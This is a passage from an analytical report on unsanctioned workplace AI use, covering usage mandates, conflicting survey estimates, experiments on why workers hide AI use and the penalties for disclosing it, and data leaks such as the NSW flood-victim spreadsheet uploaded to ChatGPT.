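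The company with the doubling target comes closest to being an exception. It labels pull requests that it attributes to AI, independently of its usage logs. Of the 113 developers with no logged AI use, 36 had written at least one pull request with the label. Another 87 developers had written one before their first logged use. Some developers were therefore using AI that the logs missed. According to He and colleagues, those identified only by the label had started using AI around the time of the announcement.

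That is consistent with the target having pushed developers towards unapproved tools, but there are more ordinary explanations. The company introduced Claude Code around the time of the June announcement, but its logs for the tool begin in July 2025, so the earliest users could have labelled pull requests without appearing in the logs. The label was rare before the announcement. The company later introduced its own agents, which may account for some of the 36. The researchers also don't know how pull requests get the label. If engineers add it themselves, someone using a forbidden tool would have good reason to leave it off.

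When the medical-device company halved its target of 200, work-related queries hardly changed on average. This is indirect evidence that the target had not been drawing much work back from outside chatbots, because some of that work should otherwise have left again when the target fell. It fits the earlier estimate, from Ruth's invented figures, that a quota pulls work back only weakly. However, the people closest to the old target sent about 20 fewer work-related queries a month, and nobody knows whether those questions went to another chatbot or were never worth asking.

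Microsoft has since created a more direct test. Shortly after the end of April 2026, it announced that most engineers would lose their Claude Code licences in about a month and should move to Copilot CLI. Murphy-Hill and colleagues ended their study before the announcement so that the forced moves would not distort their results. Any of those engineers who kept using Claude Code through a personal account after losing their licence would be using an unsanctioned tool, but Microsoft's records would show only that they had stopped using the licensed version. This may have been less tempting than it sounds, since engineers who used only Copilot CLI merged 24.9% more pull requests in the weeks they used it, against 11.4% more for those who used only Claude Code. However, the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and people don't necessarily prefer the tool that raises their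 output most.

The researchers could have learned more from the accident at the medical-device company if they had been able to count connections from company computers to public chatbots. They could then have compared branches with a target of 100 and branches with a target of 200, month by month. Fewer connections under the higher target would mean that it was bringing work back to company tools, and more would mean that it was pushing people to outside ones. The count would miss chatbot use on private phones.

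## Surveys of unsanctioned AI use

Most estimates of unsanctioned AI use come from surveys, because company logs miss much of it. The estimates range from about a fifth of workers to more than four fifths, mainly because the questions and respondents differ between surveys. Sampling error is too small to explain a range that wide. For example, PagerDuty's *66% of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services at Work* (2026) reports a margin of 2.8 percentage points for its survey of 1,250 people.

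The lowest figures come from Australia, where Jobs and Skills Australia, a government agency, cites two 2024 surveys of secret AI use at work. The highest comes from a survey by the research firm Gartner, described in Dynamic Business. The largest study, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and asked those with jobs how they used AI at work. A University of Melbourne team ran it with funding from the consultancy KPMG. Companies with something to sell paid for most of the other surveys, including those in Lenovo's *70% of Enterprise AI is Uncontrolled* and in a press release from the security firm BlackFog (2026). HCAMag's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* covers a survey by Resume Now, a careers site. Canale and Soulis cite the 2024 study by Microsoft and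 LinkedIn.

| Survey | Who answered | When | What counted | Share | Sponsor's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion Digital Agency | Australian white-collar workers | 2024 | Using generative AI secretly at work | 21% | A digital agency |
| Deloitte Access Economics | Australian employees | 2024 | Using generative AI secretly at work | 27% | Sells business advice |
| Lenovo | 6,000 full-time staff of large employers in 12 countries | December 2025 to January 2026 | Using AI outside the IT department's oversight | A fifth to a third | Sells managed devices and security |
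| Gillespie and colleagues | Employees who use AI, in 47 countries | 2024 | Using AI in ways that contravene policy | 44% | KPMG sells business advice, but the university team ran the study independently |
| BlackFog | 2,000 staff of UK and US firms with over 500 employees | November 2025 | Using tools the employer had not sanctioned | 49% | Sells software that detects unapproved AI |
| PagerDuty | Office staff outside IT, at large firms in four countries, who had used AI for work | April 2026 | Ever using tools they believed policy did not allow | 66% | Sells software for IT operations |
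| Gillespie and colleagues | Employees who use AI, in 47 countries | 2024 | Using free public tools for work | 70% | As above |
| Resume Now | 1,020 employees | May 2026 | Using personally sourced AI tools | 76% | A careers site |
| Microsoft and LinkedIn | Knowledge workers who use AI | 2024 | Bringing their own AI tools to work | 78% | Microsoft sells AI tools to employers |
| Gartner | Staff with access to a company AI tool, from 12,004 people in 40 countries | Early 2026 | Also using personal AI tools for work | 88% | Sells research and advice to employers |

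### One habit, several answers

Ruth, the invented proposal writer, pastes hospital tenders into a chatbot on her own account. She would count in Lenovo's survey because the IT department can't see the chatbot, in Gartner's because the account is personal, and in BlackFog's because her firm never approved it. PagerDuty asked about tools that people believed company policy did not allow, so she might not count in its survey if her firm has no written rule on outside chatbots. A colleague who did the same with the IT department's written permission would still count in Gartner's survey but not in BlackFog's.

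A question about policy should usually give a lower figure than a question about approval, because people can break a rule only where they think there is one. The Melbourne figure of 44% fits this, since 34% of employees in that study said their organisation had no policy on generative AI and another 19% didn't know. PagerDuty's 66% is well above BlackFog's 49%, but 86% of PagerDuty's respondents believed their company had AI policies, so most of them thought there was a rule they could break.

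Surveys may also miss unsanctioned use through personal accounts. In BlackFog's survey, 34% admitted using free versions of tools that their company had approved. Some of them might well say that their employer had sanctioned the tool, even though they used it through a private account, so BlackFog's 49% for unsanctioned use could be too low. In the Melbourne survey, 70% of AI users used free public tools, but as a measure of unsanctioned use this is too high, because some employers allow those tools. Respondents could also choose several kinds of access, and 42% had tools from their employer, so at least 12% must have used both.

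These differences make it unsafe to draw a trend through the surveys. No two of the surveys that found 78% in 2024, 49% in late 2025 and 66% in spring 2026 asked the same question, so the figures don't establish that unsanctioned use fell and then recovered. The web page *49% of Employees Use AI Tools Their Employer Has Not Sanctioned* used to state that unsanctioned use had tripled to 45% in a year, citing Verizon's breach report. Its author withdrew the claim because Verizon's series tracks how often people use AI on company devices, whether or not the employer approves.

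The 2024 figures show that bringing one's own AI tools to work was already common before the large companies issued their mandates in 2025 and 2026. The mandates therefore can't have started the habit, but they may have added to it.

### Whose answers

Many of the highest figures count only people who use AI. Microsoft and LinkedIn found that 75% of knowledge workers used generative AI at work and that 78% of those users brought their own tools, or about 59% of all knowledge workers. In the Melbourne study, 73% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year. Of these users, 44% broke policy and 70% used free tools, or about 32% and 51% of all employees. The difference was even larger when few people used AI. An early Salesforce survey of more than 14,000 workers found that over half of those using generative AI at work had no formal approval, but only 28% used it, so unapproved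 users made up about 15% of all workers surveyed.

Some surveys also count a single lapse the same as a daily habit. The 44% in the Melbourne study includes 13% who said they "rarely" broke policy, leaving 31% who did so sometimes or more often. The 61% who had avoided revealing their AI use includes 19% who had rarely done so.

How a survey recruits people also affects its results. According to HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*, only 1% of Lenovo's respondents never used AI for work, against 27% in the Melbourne study a year earlier. Lenovo surveyed only employers with at least 1,000 staff, and AI use grew between the two surveys, but such a small share of non-users suggests that Lenovo's survey also attracted people who were keen on AI.

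Sponsors' influence is more obvious in the headlines than in the results. The title of Lenovo's release says that 70% of AI in companies is uncontrolled, but the text gives the share of staff using AI beyond IT's oversight as "up to one third". The figure near 70% in the text is the share of employees who use AI every week. PagerDuty's title applies its 66% to office professionals in general, though the report explains that it covers only those who have used AI for work. On the company's blog, *Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization* (Janke, 2026) applies the figure to both groups. BlackFog (2025) first published its 49% in the announcement of a product for detecting unapproved AI. All three companies would have liked a high number but got very different ones, so their interests don't explain the spread.

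Another PagerDuty result is a reason for caution about the 66%. Of the people who admitted unauthorised use, 48% said they had faced formal consequences such as a warning or disciplinary action. If both figures are right, nearly a third of AI-using office staff at these firms had received a formal warning or worse. That seems far too many, and some respondents may have counted a pop-up message on a blocked website.

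Gillespie and colleagues think shame may have led people to underreport misuse in their anonymous survey. In it, 47% of AI users admitted to using AI in ways that could be considered inappropriate, but 63% had seen or heard of other people doing so. The gap doesn't measure how much people concealed, because several colleagues may know about the same person's misuse.

### Ninety per cent of firms

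A 2025 report from Project NANDA, a research group at MIT, is the source of one of the most repeated claims about shadow AI. According to *The 'shadow AI economy' is booming* (Lichtenberg, 2025), the report found that employees at over 90% of companies regularly used personal AI tools for work, while only 40% of companies had bought official subscriptions. The first figure is a share of companies, including those where only a few employees used personal tools, so it does not mean that nine in ten workers use unapproved tools.

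If 5% of employees everywhere used a personal chatbot for work, independently of each other, a firm with 50 staff would have a 92% chance of employing at least one of them, and a much larger firm would almost certainly do so. So even when more than 90% of firms have employees who use personal chatbots for work, the share of employees who do so could be large or small.

The report drew on interviews with representatives of 52 organisations, survey answers from 153 senior leaders and a review of more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. If the 40% describes the 52 organisations, that is about 21 of them, and even a random sample of 52 would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way. Leaders also often can't see whether their staff use personal chatbots. Those surveyed could probably say that some did, but could hardly say how many.

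The two groups of companies also overlap. If 90% have staff who use personal tools and 40% have subscriptions, at least 30% have both. Buying a subscription evidently doesn't end personal use, and Gartner found the same among employees with company tools.

### The reasons people give

Some people have no employer-provided alternative to unsanctioned tools. In Lenovo's survey, 22% of AI users said their employer did not provide AI tools for work, and 41% of workers in Resume Now's survey said they had received no tools, training or guidance. Of BlackFog's respondents, 63% thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if the company offered no approved option.

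Lack of a company tool can't be the whole explanation, since 88% of Gartner's respondents who had one also used personal tools. Many employees find the approved tools inadequate. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* reports a survey in which 52% of employees said their employer provided approved AI tools, but only 33% said the tools fully met their needs. In PagerDuty's survey, 44% had used AI to get round the limitations of approved tools. The *Work AI Index* from Glean, which sells workplace AI, found that 54% of the people who gained most from AI used unapproved tools or used approved ones in ways that broke the rules. It attributes much of this to official systems that are too slow or too narrow.

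According to the Law Gazette, the MIT report describes a corporate lawyer who preferred a $20-a-month consumer product to the specialised contract-analysis tool her organisation had bought for $50,000. Lichtenberg reports that users praised their personal tools as flexible and easy to fit into their work, and that familiarity with these tools made people less patient with the company's. These findings support the prediction from the older field studies that people go outside the official system where it fits the job badly.

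Time pressure also matters. Gartner's respondents used personal tools to save time, and 60% of BlackFog's respondents agreed that unsanctioned tools were worth the security risk if they helped people work faster or meet deadlines. Agreeing with a pollster's statement is weaker evidence than giving a reason unprompted, and "work faster" would also appeal to people with no deadline.

Familiarity may be the most underrated reason for using unsanctioned tools. In PagerDuty's survey, 89% of those who had used AI for work had first used an AI tool at work after using it in their personal life. This supports the suggestion that people under deadline may choose an outside chatbot just because they already know it. When PagerDuty asked what had led people to bring these tools to work, 45% said they saw ways to be more efficient, 43% said AI had become more accepted in their workplace, and 40% said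 their organisation had formally approved or introduced AI tools. The last answer could mean that people moved to the approved tool, or that the firm's enthusiasm made them feel free to use their own. PagerDuty's published reasons do not include an order to use AI.

### Executives

MarketingProfs' *The Use of Unapproved AI Tools by Employees* reports on an August 2025 survey of 1,003 employed Americans, in which executives and senior managers were the most likely to say they used unapproved tools. In PagerDuty's survey, 46% of senior leaders said they would rather use AI without telling anyone than risk being told they couldn't, compared with 39% of all respondents. BlackFog found that 69% of presidents and top executives thought speed mattered more than privacy or security, compared with 37% of administrative staff. That question measured attitudes, so the gap doesn't show that executives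 use unsanctioned tools nearly twice as often.

The Melbourne study has the most careful evidence, although it compares income groups. High earners were more likely to contravene AI policies even after the researchers allowed for how often people used AI. The difference was small, and income accounted for about 3% of the variation.

Executives may have more to gain from a faster tool, or more freedom to choose one. They may also be less afraid to answer truthfully, because fewer people above them could find out. In PagerDuty's survey, 81% of respondents believed that AI rules, or the way their company applied them, differed for leaders, and 78% of the senior leaders agreed. Executives who order staff to use AI while using unapproved tools themselves could make staff feel less bound to use the approved tools. Nobody seems to have tested this.

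Staff do not always hide their use of unapproved tools from their managers. The Journal of Accountancy reports that 57% of those using such tools said their direct managers knew.

### Firms that require, encourage, ignore or ban AI

The most useful survey for judging whether mandates cause unsanctioned AI use would compare how common such use is in firms that require AI and in firms that only encourage, ignore or ban it. No published survey appears to have made the full comparison, but two have made part of it.

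About half of the AI users surveyed by Gillespie and colleagues said they had uploaded company information or copyrighted material to public AI tools. The researchers also broke down such behaviour by the employer's policy on generative AI.

| Employer's policy on generative AI | Employees reporting this policy | AI users reporting such behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Bans it | 6% | 67% |
| Guides its use | 41% | 56% |
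| Employee doesn't know | 19% | 38% |
| None | 34% | 33% |

Gillespie and colleagues suggest that outright bans may be ineffective. But the table covers only people who use AI, so it could look the same if bans worked fairly well. For example, two firms might have 100 people each. At the firm without a policy, 75 people use AI and 25 of them (33%) upload something sensitive. At the other firm, a ban stops 45 of the 75 people who would otherwise use AI, leaving 30 users, of whom 20 (67%) upload something sensitive. The share of users who upload something sensitive is twice as high at the firm with the ban, but the number of people doing it is a fifth lower.

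Firms may also impose bans because their staff are already careless. Canale and Soulis recount that Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after it found that employees had uploaded source code to a public chatbot. Some firms, such as banks, are also more likely than others to have both a policy and confidential data. Finding out which explanation is right would require data from before and after a policy began, covering all employees, including those who stopped using AI. In a survey of AI users by the accountancy firm EisnerAmper, 28% said they would continue if their employer banned it, according to Tech.co, though they may not act as they predicted.

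The other partial comparison, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), has better data but a less useful outcome. In late 2024, the researchers worked with the national statistics office to survey 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that chatbots can readily help with, such as accountancy, teaching and software development. About 43% of employers encouraged chatbots, 21% allowed them and 6% prohibited them. The researchers compared workers of similar age, experience and occupation.

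| What the employer did | Had used a chatbot at work | Used one daily |
|---|---|---|
| No encouragement, company chatbot or training | 41% | 7% |
| Encouraged use only | 76% | 18% |
| Encouragement, company chatbot and training | 93% | 28% |

Employers in the first two groups provided no chatbot, so nearly all chatbot users in those groups must have used outside products. Encouragement alone was associated with a 35-point rise in that use. A company chatbot without encouragement was associated with a smaller rise, to 57%. A manager's approval seems to have mattered more here than access to a company chatbot.

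This is the closest evidence that pressure from management increases the use of outside tools, but it is weak. A firm that urges its staff to use chatbots and supplies none may consider ChatGPT approved. The survey measured any use and had no category for employers that required it. Employers might also encourage chatbots because their staff are enthusiastic about them. Firms' observable characteristics explain little of why some encouraged chatbots and others didn't, and the results hold after controlling for them, but Humlum and Vestergaard still treat these comparisons as descriptive.

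Among Danish employers that encouraged chatbots, 39% had no company version, so about one worker in six had an employer that wanted them to use AI but didn't provide it. Whether these workers' use is unsanctioned depends on whether the employer approved an account.

A better survey would need to be large, mainly because bans are uncommon. PYMNTS's *Employers Encourage AI at Work, With or Without Guardrails* found that 68% of American workers who use AI say their employer encourages it, and under 7% say their employer discourages it. The Danish and Melbourne studies both found a 6% rate of bans. At that rate, a poll of 1,250 people would include about 75 who work under one.

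Part of the comparison may not need a new survey. The Melbourne questionnaire asked employees whether their organisation encouraged people to use AI, and asked those who used AI whether they had broken its policies, so the researchers could compare the two sets of answers. They would need to add a question about compulsory use, which should distinguish a usage quota from an output target because the two may have opposite effects.

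## Experiments and interviews on hiding AI use

Few of the people who hide their AI use at work are breaking a ban. In the University of Melbourne's survey, 61% of AI users had at some point avoided revealing their use, but only 6% of employees said their employer banned generative AI. Interviews suggest why people hide AI use that their employer allows, and experiments show how disclosing it can harm them.

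### Hiding as a skill

For *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people in law, marketing, software and other office work. All used generative AI at least weekly, and none worked for an organisation that explicitly prohibited it. Many removed the signs of AI from their work before anyone else saw it.

Some hid their AI use to avoid disapproval. A trainee solicitor thought that older colleagues looked down on AI and that it was "best not to agitate them". A cybersecurity engineer kept quiet because her employer's AI policy was still a draft. Others were proud of hiding it. They found AI writing generic and saw their ability to spot and correct its faults as proof that they knew their job. A lecturer used the guidelines for catching AI use among his students to keep words like "delves" and "underscores" out of his own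 writing. "If you're very clever, no one actually knows you've used it," he said. A manager's permission gives such a person no reason to be more open, because he sees removing the traces of AI as part of doing the work well.

Hiding AI use can also raise someone's standing. A social media manager used an AI tool to fix a colleague's spreadsheet formulas and didn't tell her, so she thought he was a genius and would come to him again. She also missed the chance to learn to fix such formulas herself.

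These interviews took place between December 2024 and January 2025, before most of the big company mandates. A sample of nineteen people can show that a motive exists but not how common it is.

Some freelancers who don't mention using AI aren't trying to hide it. For *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 41 freelancers. Sixteen would mention AI only if the client asked, five volunteered the information and three would not disclose it at all. Most did not fear the client's reaction. They thought bringing it up would be as odd as telling a boss which program they used for email, and many assumed the client could tell anyway. In a survey, nearly two-thirds of freelancers believed that clients could usually spot AI from the work itself, but clients rated their own ability to do so at 3.1 out of 5, barely above the midpoint. A freelancer may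 therefore take a client's silence as consent when the client doesn't know AI was used. About 26% of clients expected freelancers to volunteer that they had used AI, but only 9% of freelancers said they would.

### Worse work to look independent

People don't always know or admit their motives. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, instead watched what workers did when someone could see how much they relied on AI. He hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork to label blurred pictures, and analysed the work of the 449 who let him keep their data.

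Each worker saw 50 pictures and sorted them into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. After each answer, the worker saw an AI recommendation and, if it differed, could keep the original answer or switch. Workers knew that the AI was right 85% of the time. They earned $10, and Almog told them that 30% would be chosen for a second session at double the pay, based partly on scores from a human resources specialist.

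He then randomly varied what the specialist would see. For a third of the workers, the specialist would see only the share of their final answers that were correct. For the rest, the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew that the specialist had been told to look for people who would be accurate at the same task with the same AI, which gave the specialist no obvious reason to value independence from the AI.

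| Result | AI use private | AI use visible |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures on which the worker switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| The same, counting only pictures on which the AI disagreed | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| First answers that were correct | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Final answers that were correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |

The difference in first answers could easily be chance, but the other differences are statistically significant at the 1% level. Workers whose AI use was visible spent about two seconds longer on each first answer, without getting more of them right. They also didn't become better at telling good recommendations from bad ones. When Almog cancelled 14% of the switches in the private group's data at random, that group's gain from the AI fell from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4, almost the same as the visible group's 20.3.

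Afterwards, each worker chose one of three compliments to appear on their public profile. In the private group, 11.9% chose praise for confidence in their own judgement over praise for effort or skill, compared with 25.8% of the visible group, who had heard that the profile would also show whether they used AI more than average. Almog had reminded the visible group in the instructions that heavy AI use might worry future employers, which may have prompted some of the concern. But he hadn't mentioned this before the labelling task, where people had already cut back on AI.

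Almog tried to reassure half of the visible group by telling them that the specialist knew about their strong track record, but they used the AI no more than the other half did. Several said that this had raised expectations of them, which they tried to meet by using less AI.

The workers were probably right to expect a penalty, because they imposed one themselves. When Almog rehired some of them to score other workers' profiles, each extra percentage point of accuracy raised the score by about 1 point, and each extra percentage point of AI use lowered it by 0.36. They penalized AI use even though their bonus depended on how accurate their matched partner was with the AI's help.

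In Almog's mathematical model, such a penalty makes workers less willing to switch to the AI's answer. The AI is right 85% of the time, so a worker who wants only to be accurate should switch whenever she is less than 85% sure of her own answer. With the penalty the workers imposed, that threshold falls to 49%. Suppose she is 60% sure that a picture shows a bear and the AI recommends "dog". Switching would raise her expected accuracy on that picture by 25 points, but the penalty is equivalent to losing 36, so she keeps "bear".

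The workers in this experiment had to either use the AI in view of the specialist or do without it. Ruth, the invented proposal writer, can also use AI secretly. If her firm showed her use of the approved assistant to people who might think less of her for it, she would have another reason to use the chatbot at home, where the firm has no record of it.

### What openness costs

Reif, Larrick and Soll tested whether such fears are justified more generally in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (2025). In four experiments with 4,439 people, those who used AI at work expected and received worse judgements of their competence and motivation. An earlier poster on the research, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), reports that people rated an employee who got help from AI as lazier and less competent than one who got other help or none. In a hiring task with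 money at stake, people who didn't use AI hired AI users at a lower rate.

In the experiments in Schilke and Reimann's *The transparency dilemma* (2025), people trusted others less when those others disclosed that they had used AI. There were 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Making disclosure compulsory didn't prevent the loss of trust. The researchers also found that people lose even more trust if somebody else exposes their AI use (*Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*).

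Whether hiding AI use is the better choice therefore depends on the chance of getting caught. If Ruth would lose 10 units of trust by disclosing and 20 by being exposed, she does better to stay silent as long as the chance of exposure is below one in two. As AI writing becomes harder to recognise, that chance falls and the incentive to stay silent grows.

*How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour* reports that people stigmatise colleagues who use AI as dependent on it, and then help them less. Clients can also be wary of AI use. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people rated invented advertisements for family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never did, and were less willing to book an appointment with them. The effect was stronger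 among younger participants, so the stigma may not disappear as older people retire.

### Two groups of engineers

Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, asked 1,026 software engineers to review identical Python code. Those who believed the programmer had used AI rated the programmer's competence 9% lower. LeadDev, a site for engineering managers, reports that the penalty was 6% for men and 13% for women, and that men who didn't use AI rated women who did 26% lower.

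Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, found no such penalty. In late 2025, 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed four pieces of code. The researchers randomly varied whether a note with the code said that the author had used AI, and whether it described the author as junior or very senior. The AI note made no detectable difference to how reviewers rated the code or its author. Reviewers did judge the same code worse when the note described its author as junior, so they were evidently paying attention to at least some of the information about the author.

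The two results are consistent once reviewers' own AI use is taken into account. Butler and colleagues report that in the earlier experiment, at a large Chinese technology company, the penalty was 0.46 standard deviations among reviewers who had not adopted AI and only 0.02 among the 41% who had. Weighting the penalties by these shares gives 0.59 × 0.46 + 0.41 × 0.02, or about 0.28, close to the overall penalty of 0.31. At Microsoft, 97.8% of reviewers used AI to write code, so the same calculation gives a penalty of about 0.03, too small for the Microsoft experiment to have detected.

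So the studies probably describe different workplaces and do not conflict. Some caution is needed, though, because the Microsoft researchers didn't check whether reviewers noticed the AI note. In a sample of written feedback, reviewers mentioned AI in only 28 of 238 reviews of code that carried the note. Microsoft also employs most of the researchers and sells AI coding tools.

Almog's workers, however, had all used the AI themselves and still marked others down for using it. Schilke and Reimann found that the penalty was smaller among people who liked technology, but it didn't disappear. The results may differ because the Microsoft note said only that the author had used AI, whereas Almog's profiles showed how often people had abandoned their own answer for the AI's. Where AI use is normal, people may stop minding that a colleague uses it but still mind if the colleague defers to it.

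### Unread work from colleagues

Other research at Microsoft supports this distinction. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) asked staff what they considered good and bad practice when they received a colleague's AI-assisted work. Of about 990 who answered, 64% said the sender should have read and checked it. Only 12% mentioned disclosing AI use, and 5% rejected the idea of special disclosure or thought it worse not to use AI at all. Respondents answered in their own words, so more of them might have wanted disclosure if asked about it directly.

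About 19% complained that colleagues who skip the checking leave it to the reader. Choudhuri and colleagues cite a survey in which 38% of American desk workers had received "workslop" (low-quality AI-generated work) and estimated that dealing with it took them 3.4 hours a month. The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI 'workslop' is rotting companies from the inside* (2026) describes the same problem, and a loss of trust between colleagues, at the companies that pushed hardest to adopt generative AI.

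When nobody says how a document was written, readers have to guess how carefully to check it. Some of Choudhuri's respondents looked for stock phrases as evidence that nobody had read the text. One of Xia's interviewees, who wrote bids for tenders, could easily tell when colleagues had pasted in an answer from ChatGPT, and let them know with a joke. But readers mainly catch careless use this way. Thorough editing removes the signs, so colleagues rarely learn that the good documents had AI help too. The work they recognise as AI-assisted is therefore worse than AI-assisted work in general, which could make the stigma persist even in an office where almost everyone uses the tools.

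### Whether a mandate removes the stigma

A mandate might reduce the stigma by turning non-users into users, since nearly all of the penalty in the engineering study came from non-users. But the reviewers in that study chose whether to adopt AI, and those who thought well of it were presumably more likely to do so. A reviewer who sends 100 trivial prompts to meet a quota counts as a user in the firm's records, but may not respect colleagues who rely on AI any more than before.

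*Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025) reports that a company installed its AI coding assistant on every work device and promoted it to all staff, but adoption among 28,698 engineers remained low and uneven. Use was voluntary, so the case doesn't show what a mandate would have done.

Hwang and colleagues showed 100 freelancers AI policies that clients had written, and the more a policy encouraged AI, the more willing the freelancers were to disclose using it. Clients most wanted disclosure when they discouraged or banned AI, but freelancers were least willing to disclose then because they would be admitting that they had gone against the client's policy. A mandate could therefore make staff more open with their managers by making it clear that AI use is allowed. It would do less to reassure colleagues who suspect laziness, and nothing to reassure clients, who aren't subject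 to it. The hospitals that buy from Ruth's firm may still think less of a proposal if they know a chatbot helped to write it.

### What people say about themselves

People who hide AI use from colleagues may hide it from researchers too. Almog cites Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas (2025), who found that people under-reported their AI use to make a better impression, even in a university survey with little at stake.

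Researchers can look for hidden AI use by asking people about others as well as themselves, since it is less embarrassing to say that a colleague uses AI. In the Melbourne survey, more people reported inappropriate use by others than admitted to it themselves. But several people may report the same careless colleague, and nobody will report someone who successfully removes the signs of AI, so the true figure need not lie between the two.

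Surveys that understate outside AI use would still show the right trend if the share of users who deny it stayed constant, but a mandate could change that share. Suppose 40% of a firm's staff use outside chatbots and a quarter of those users deny it, so a survey finds 30%. The firm then makes its own assistant compulsory and threatens to discipline anyone who uses another tool. If outside use rises to 50% but half of the users now deny it, the next survey finds 25% and shows a decline even though use has grown.

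Answers about approved tools, by contrast, are likely to overstate use, because employees under a quota make a good impression by saying they use the assistant constantly.

### The double bind

A usage quota rewards people for visible AI use, but colleagues and clients may think less of them for it. These pressures often come from different people, so staff can satisfy both. Ruth's manager sees the number of prompts in the usage logs, while her colleagues and clients see the proposals. She can send her 100 prompts and then remove every sign of AI from her proposals. The firm then has a record of heavy use, but people reading the proposals don't know which parts to check.

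A worker cannot hide her AI use from the person who judges her competence if that person also counts her prompts, as managers do where AI use is part of performance reviews. The firm could try to cancel the penalty by rewarding use, but Almog's model suggests that the right reward is hard to set. With a penalty of 0.36 for each point of AI use, a reward of 0.36 would bring workers back to the best threshold, at which they switch to the AI's answer whenever they are less than 85% sure of their own. A reward of 0.50 would raise the threshold to 99%. Someone who was 90% sure of her own answer would then switch to the answer of an AI that is right 85% of the time, so too much reward makes the work less accurate, as too much shame does.

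Some employees describe parts of this bind. One of Choudhuri's respondents thought it good practice to acknowledge AI's contribution, but said that everyone at work put their writing through AI without saying so, "because they tell me to". Employees can also feel pressure to hide AI's failures. In a small survey of mostly heavy AI users, reported in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (Wei, Subbiah and colleagues, 2026), a lecturer would not tell colleagues about a failed AI experiment because they were "in love with AI". Under a mandate, staff may hide AI's failures from managers as well as its successes from clients.

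None of these experiments put workers under a quota, so none directly tests the double bind. Researchers could adapt Almog's task to do so by randomly assigning some workers a minimum number of AI consultations and, separately, making AI use visible to the evaluator for some workers. Everyone would also have access to a second AI tool that the evaluator couldn't see. If a quota and visibility together pushed more people to the second tool than either did alone, the bind would be a cause of hidden use. If workers instead padded their consultations with the first tool and ignored its advice, they would be gaming the metric without moving to another tool.

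## Data leaks through unsanctioned tools and agents

Ruth, the invented proposal writer, can remove every sign of the chatbot from her proposal, but the chatbot's provider still has a copy of the hospital's tender.

### How a document leaves a company

A leak like this can happen without an attacker or a technical fault. Ruth has permission to open the tender, so the firm's access controls correctly let her in, and she can paste it into her own chatbot in a few seconds.

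The provider may now keep the text or train its models on it, under the terms Ruth accepted as a private customer. The Dutch data protection authority has warned that such text could resurface in answers to other people, according to Rankiteo's *Dutch privacy watchdog warns of rising AI chatbot data leaks*. If the firm had bought the account, it could have negotiated how long the provider keeps its data, but without a contract it has no such terms to enforce.

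The firm also has no log of what she sent. Its own assistant may keep every prompt, as the Chinese medical-device company's did, but when she uses the home chatbot, the firm may know only that one of its computers connected to the site. If Ruth leaves in June and the hospital asks in September who has seen its tender, the best record of what she pasted will be in a former employee's account.

Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* explains that a company expecting a lawsuit must preserve relevant records, which can include prompts and AI answers, but it can't preserve records in a system it doesn't know about. The article suggests looking for unapproved tools in network traffic, browser data, sign-on logs and expense claims for AI subscriptions. An expense claim can show that Ruth paid for a chatbot, but not which tenders she gave it.

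Whether Ruth has caused a data breach depends on the definition. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) defines a breach as any event that potentially puts personal, financial or confidential records at risk, so pasting a confidential tender into a chatbot would count. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) requires confirmation that the data reached an unauthorised party, so the paste would count only if the chatbot's provider is one. The Dutch regulator's definition covers only personal data. A tender consists mostly of specifications and delivery dates, so the firm might have nothing to report to a privacy regulator even if it found out.

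### Samsung and three public bodies

In the best-known company case, Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 because employees had uploaded source code to them. Samsung probably had no general ban at the time of the uploads, so the employees may have broken rules about source code without using a forbidden tool. Source code is not personal data, so a company in Samsung's position would not usually have to report such a leak to a privacy regulator. Other companies may have had similar leaks that never became public.

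Public bodies hold a lot of personal data and often have to notify people when it leaks, so their leaks are better documented. The fullest account comes from the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority, an Australian state agency that helps communities recover from disasters. Between 12 and 15 March 2025, a temporary staff member uploaded a spreadsheet to ChatGPT, which the agency had not authorised. The spreadsheet had 10 columns and more than 12,000 rows about people who had applied for help with flood-prone homes. According to the agency's *Resilient Homes Program data breach*, it included names, addresses, dates of birth and some sensitive health information.

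The agency disclosed the leak on a public holiday in October, nearly seven months later. iTnews' *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT* reported that up to 3,000 people were affected. Outside forensic analysts later put the number at 2,031. The data had left as a single file, which gave the analysts an advantage that the hospital in Ruth's case would lack. If the employee had typed in the applicants' details over several months, it would have been much harder to work out who was affected.

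The NSW Reconstruction Authority said in its first statement, *Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program data breach*, that it had no evidence the information had become public but could not rule this out. It has since found no evidence that a third party accessed the information. The known harm is therefore the loss of control over the data, the distress of the applicants and the cost of the response. An independent review found weaknesses in governance, training and data security. The agency has since limited manual downloads from its core systems and blocked uploads of personal information to AI tools.

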